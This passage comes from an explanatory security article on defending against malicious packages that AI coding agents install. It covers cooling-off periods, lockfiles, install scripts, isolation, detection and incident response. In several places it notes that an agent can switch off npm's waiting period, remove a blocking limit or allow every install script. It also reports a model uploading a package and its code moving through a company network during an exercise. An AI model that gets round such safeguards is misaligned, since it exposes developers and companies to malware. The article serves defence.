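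An internal registry or firewall protects a machine only if the machine has no other route to the public registries. An agent can specify a different registry in its command or accept one named in a project's files, as most agents did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. A command such as `curl <address> | sh` uses no registry. The company must therefore also block direct connections to npm, PyPI and unknown download sites.

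### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period blocks a package version until a set time after its publication, in the hope that someone will find any malware first. The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added such a setting in September 2025, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration*. npm followed in February 2026 with `min-release-age`, which is set in days. uv, an installer for Python, has the option `exclude-newer`.

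Robert, a technical blogger who checked the release dates in npm's registry, notes that pnpm 11 has blocked package versions less than 24 hours old by default since 28 April 2026. npm applies no waiting period unless the user sets one. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* recommends Yarn over npm for reasons like this and tells developers to set a three-day wait. It also says npm runs install scripts by default, which is no longer true of npm 12.

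Waiting even one day before installing a new release would have stopped several attacks in 2026. On 31 March, attackers replaced axios, a popular package for making web requests, with a version that gave them remote control of the victim's machine. The danger lasted from 00:21 to 03:29 UTC, according to ppb1701's personal blog post *Do Not Blow Your Cover*. The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded during Anthropic's exercise was public for about an hour.

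The wait applies to each version separately, so an attacker can't avoid it by claiming a name, publishing a harmless version and releasing a malicious one a month later. A machine with a seven-day rule will keep installing the harmless version until the malicious one is a week old. The attacker could get around this by writing a first version that fetches instructions from a server whenever it runs, and changing those instructions later.

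Waiting also delays security fixes. If the rule blocks a repaired version, npm's automatic repair command keeps the flawed one and reports an error, according to npm's *Config*. npm's setting originally allowed no exceptions, but users can now exempt chosen packages. A company can exempt its own internal packages, provided it also owns their scope on the public registry.

Waiting a week before installing newly uploaded code gives security companies and volunteers more time to scan it for malware. They scan without waiting for complaints, so the delay can help even if everyone waits and there are no early victims to raise the alarm. One of these scanners found the package that used Clerk's command. Waiting helps less against malware that scanners miss, because a victim may then have to discover it.

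An agent can also switch the rule off. npm gives priority to options in the command, then to environment variables, the project's settings and the user's settings. An agent that can write an install command can therefore override the waiting period for that command. A project downloaded from a stranger can also contain a settings file that overrides the user's rule.

When the age limit blocks a package, npm's error message gives an agent little reason to stop. *ARTIFACTORY*, a support page from the registry software vendor JFrog, reproduces the message, which includes a cut-off date followed by a suggestion that the user is probably "requesting a package version that doesn't exist". An agent might respond by trying another name or removing the limit. No published test shows how often agents do either. A company can avoid the problem by enforcing the age limit in its own registry or firewall,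 where options in the agent's command have no effect.

npx needs particular care. makandra's *Baseline npm security* warns that it bypasses settings a developer has made for a project, and recommends repeating them in the user's own settings file. npx does apply the waiting period once it reads the setting, as a proposed repair to npm's code shows (Sanjays2402, in *fix(libnpmexec): honor min-release-age-exclude in npx*). The fault described there was that npx ignored the list of exemptions and so blocked too much.

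### Lockfiles and the first install

npm has created lockfiles by default since 2017. Besides version numbers, a lockfile records each package's checksum. When another machine installs from the lockfile, npm calculates the checksum of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. The command `npm ci` also refuses to change the lockfile, so a build machine gets exactly the packages the team chose. pip has offered a similar check, `--require-hashes`, since 2016.

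This protection begins only after the first install, which creates the record. If an agent runs `npm install acme-setup` and an attacker owns that name, npm downloads the attacker's package, calculates its checksum and writes the checksum into the lockfile. On every later install, npm then checks that it has received the same malicious package.

If a project does not already contain a package, a one-off command such as `npx acme-setup` puts it in npm's cache, outside the project. The lockfile has no entry to check the download against, and npx does not add one, so a colleague who reviews the agent's changes by looking for new lines in the lockfile will not see the package. makandra advises installing regularly used tools as development dependencies, which gives them an entry in the lockfile and lets the project's settings apply.

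Lockfiles take little work beyond updating them before old security flaws pile up. They help most when an attacker takes over a package that a team already uses, as happened to MemTensor's customers, because machines keep installing the older, clean version until somebody updates the lockfile.

### Install scripts

pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, 18 months before npm 12. Bun, another JavaScript tool, runs them only for packages that a project lists as trusted, according to Robert.

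When a developer approves a package's script in npm 12, the approval covers only that version of the package by default. A stricter setting makes the whole install fail if any package has an unreviewed script. npm's documentation lists the same script settings for npx, so npm 12 would probably have stopped the package that used Clerk's command from sending anything.

npm 12's block on dependencies from Git repositories also closes a less obvious route. GitHub explains that a settings file in such a dependency could replace the Git program that npm runs, which let an attacker's code run even if the user had turned scripts off.

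Many machines probably still lack these protections. npm comes with Node, and when npm 12 was released, users were asking for it to be added to Node 24 and Node 26, the versions then in active use. Anyone who has not upgraded npm separately may have the old defaults.

If the block breaks a package that needs its script, an agent could approve the script with a terminal command or use npm's option to allow every script. Changes to the list of approved scripts in `package.json` therefore deserve human review, though an override in a single command won't appear in that file.

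In Python, the option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept only wheels, so it never runs a `setup.py` file. Packages without a suitable wheel will not install. Neither npm's block nor this option stops code that runs when a program loads the package.

### Isolation and network limits

Some malicious code will get past all these checks, so companies also have to limit what it can reach. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes Schneier as writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He was writing about prompt injection, but an agent is no safer when it installs a stranger's package while following a legitimate manual.

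A company can run each agent in a container or virtual machine that holds little besides a copy of the project, with no SSH keys, saved passwords, cloud credentials or release tokens. Malicious code running there could still read the project's source code and any token the agent needs for its work. Deleting the environment after each task also removes any malicious code installed in it.

Removing credentials from the machine matters as much as isolating it. In the accident at Anthropic, the security company's scanner was meant to run untrusted packages, but according to McKerchar it held credentials that let the model's code move through the company's network.

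If an agent's environment can contact only a few approved addresses, malicious code that has been installed may be unable to send out the data it finds or download a second program. At its 2025 launch, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex installed a project's packages in a setup stage and then cut off internet access while the agent worked. In October 2025 Anthropic added an option to Claude Code that restricts which folders commands can change and which domains they can contact.

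A short list of approved addresses still leaves gaps. Many agents need GitHub, but the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 published stolen secrets in GitHub repositories. The SolarWinds backdoor hid its first reports in DNS lookups, which a filter on web traffic would miss. If the list includes the public npm registry, the agent can still download the malicious package.

Isolation makes some work slower or impossible. An agent without credentials cannot test a program against a real database or release a new version, so somebody has to issue it temporary credentials with narrow permissions or do those tasks by hand.

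Isolation also does not cover what the agent produces. If the agent adds a malicious package to the project's dependencies and a developer accepts the change, the package will run on the developer's laptop and the company's build machines. New dependencies have to be reviewed before the work leaves the isolated environment.

### One package under four sets of controls

Suppose Acme's documentation contains the line `npx acme-setup`, but Acme never published a package with that name. An attacker registered the name two days ago and put malicious code in the package's main command, so npm 12's block on install scripts has no effect. No scanner has reported the package. A developer asks an agent to connect a program to Acme, and the agent reads the line and runs it.

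The table shows what happens on that day, and what would happen if the attacker had registered the package eight days ago instead.

| Control | Package is two days old | Package is eight days old |
|---|---|---|
| None | npx downloads the package and runs it with the developer's access | Same result |
| Seven-day cooling-off period | npx finds no version old enough and stops with an error | npx downloads the package and runs it with the developer's access |
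| Approved list | The company's registry refuses the request | Same result |
| Isolation alone | The code runs but finds no valuable credentials | Same result |

The extra six days change the outcome only for the cooling-off period. That rule doesn't check whether the package is safe, so it helps only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. If npm removes the package within the week, the attack fails even on the machine with no controls.

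The dates in Clerk's case suggest that a malicious package may be detected only shortly before or after a waiting period ends. If the package was published on 24 July, a seven-day wait would have ended on 31 July. The public collection of malicious packages listed it by 27 July, in time for a firewall that used the collection to block it. Amazon's scanner did not flag it until 4 August, which would have been four days too late for a company that relied only on Amazon's findings.

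The cooling-off result also assumes that the rule is in a settings file that npx reads and that the agent does not override it. Neither assumption would be needed if the company's registry enforced the age limit.

The approved list blocks `acme-setup` on both days because nobody at the company has approved it. But if the developer then requests the package, a reviewer who sees that the name matches Acme's manual may approve it, and may be more comfortable doing so on day eight than on day two.

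If isolation is the only safeguard, the attacker's code runs both times. It can send out a copy of the source code if the network rules allow, and it can alter the project, as setup tools normally do. A developer who accepts those changes could spread the attack beyond the isolated environment.

An age limit and isolation together cover much of what each misses. The age limit blocks the two-day-old package, and isolation reduces the damage the eight-day-old one can do. A small company without the staff for an approved list could reasonably start with these two controls. A lockfile wouldn't help with either package, because the command is a one-off npx.

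### Detecting an install

Antivirus software often misses a new malicious package. It works partly by comparing files with records of known malware, and a package that appeared two days ago has no record yet. It also looks for suspicious behaviour, but ordinary development looks suspicious too, because installers constantly start other programs, unpack thousands of files and contact servers. The package that used Clerk's command sent a short message with the names of the user and the machine, much like the usage statistics that legitimate tools collect. An attacker can also leave the harmful part out of the package and have the package download it later, as happened with `checkout-mobile-bnpl`.

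Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records and analyses what programs do on each machine. 三村 warns that EDR alone has difficulty detecting these installs. 三村 adds that agents can pick up commands from GitHub pages, problem reports, emails and support tickets, so watching only for visits to llms.txt files would miss many cases.

EDR data is still useful. If it records the process chain, a company can search for npm, npx or pip commands that a coding agent started. But the chain can be incomplete and doesn't show whether a package is safe, so this search works best with a list of packages the company already uses. Staff would soon ignore alerts if every agent install triggered one, and limiting alerts to packages new to the company might prevent that.

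An internal registry can supply that second alert, because it receives every request. It can also report requests for packages that do not exist, which may mean that an agent has invented a name or found an unclaimed one in a manual. The company can then block the name and warn the vendor before an attacker claims it. This takes almost no extra work if the registry already keeps logs.

To trace an install afterwards, a company needs to know which agent ran the command, on whose behalf, which page it had read, and the exact version and checksum of the package. The agent's session log usually contains the page and the command. npm also keeps logs, but by default only the ten most recent files, according to its configuration page, so a busy agent could cause the record of a bad install to be deleted within a day. Companies should copy these records to a separate system, where malicious code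 on the machine cannot alter them.

### After a bad install

Deleting an infected package is not enough to clean a machine. In May 2026 a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a post on a developers' site, describes how the worm added entries to two settings files on infected machines. One entry made the code editor VS Code run a command whenever the developer opened the project folder, and the other ran a command whenever a Claude Code session started. Both entries would remain after someone removed the package.

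Public guidance on npm attacks covers much of the response. In an alert on 23 September 2025, after the first Shai-Hulud attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. It also advised them to search their lockfiles and stored copies of packages for affected versions, and to block connections to webhook.site. That site records incoming web requests, and a similar service received reports from the package that used Clerk's command.

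For an install by a coding agent, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine, but keep its disk. The session log, npm's logs and the npx folder in npm's cache can show what the agent installed and why.
2. From a different, clean machine, replace every credential that the agent's account could reach. Changing a password on the infected machine could hand the new one to the attacker.
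3. Rebuild the machine from a clean copy. Before reusing the project, check its editor and agent settings for commands that nobody on the team added.
4. Search other machines, lockfiles and the internal registry for the same package, and block its name.
5. If the package ran on a build machine, examine every release made since then and warn customers if any may have been altered.
6. Report the package to the registry and the mistaken command to whoever published it.

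ppb1701 gave similarly strict advice after the axios attack: treat the machine as fully compromised and replace everything. That may be excessive if records show that npm blocked the package's scripts and no program ever loaded it. But agents usually run what they install, and few developers keep the logs that could prove otherwise, so a company that cannot tell should assume that the code ran.

The response takes much less work if the agent ran in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. The company can save the logs, delete the environment, replace the one or two tokens it contained and review the changes the agent made to the project. If the agent had run under a developer's own account, the company might have to replace passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials across dozens of systems after the same install.
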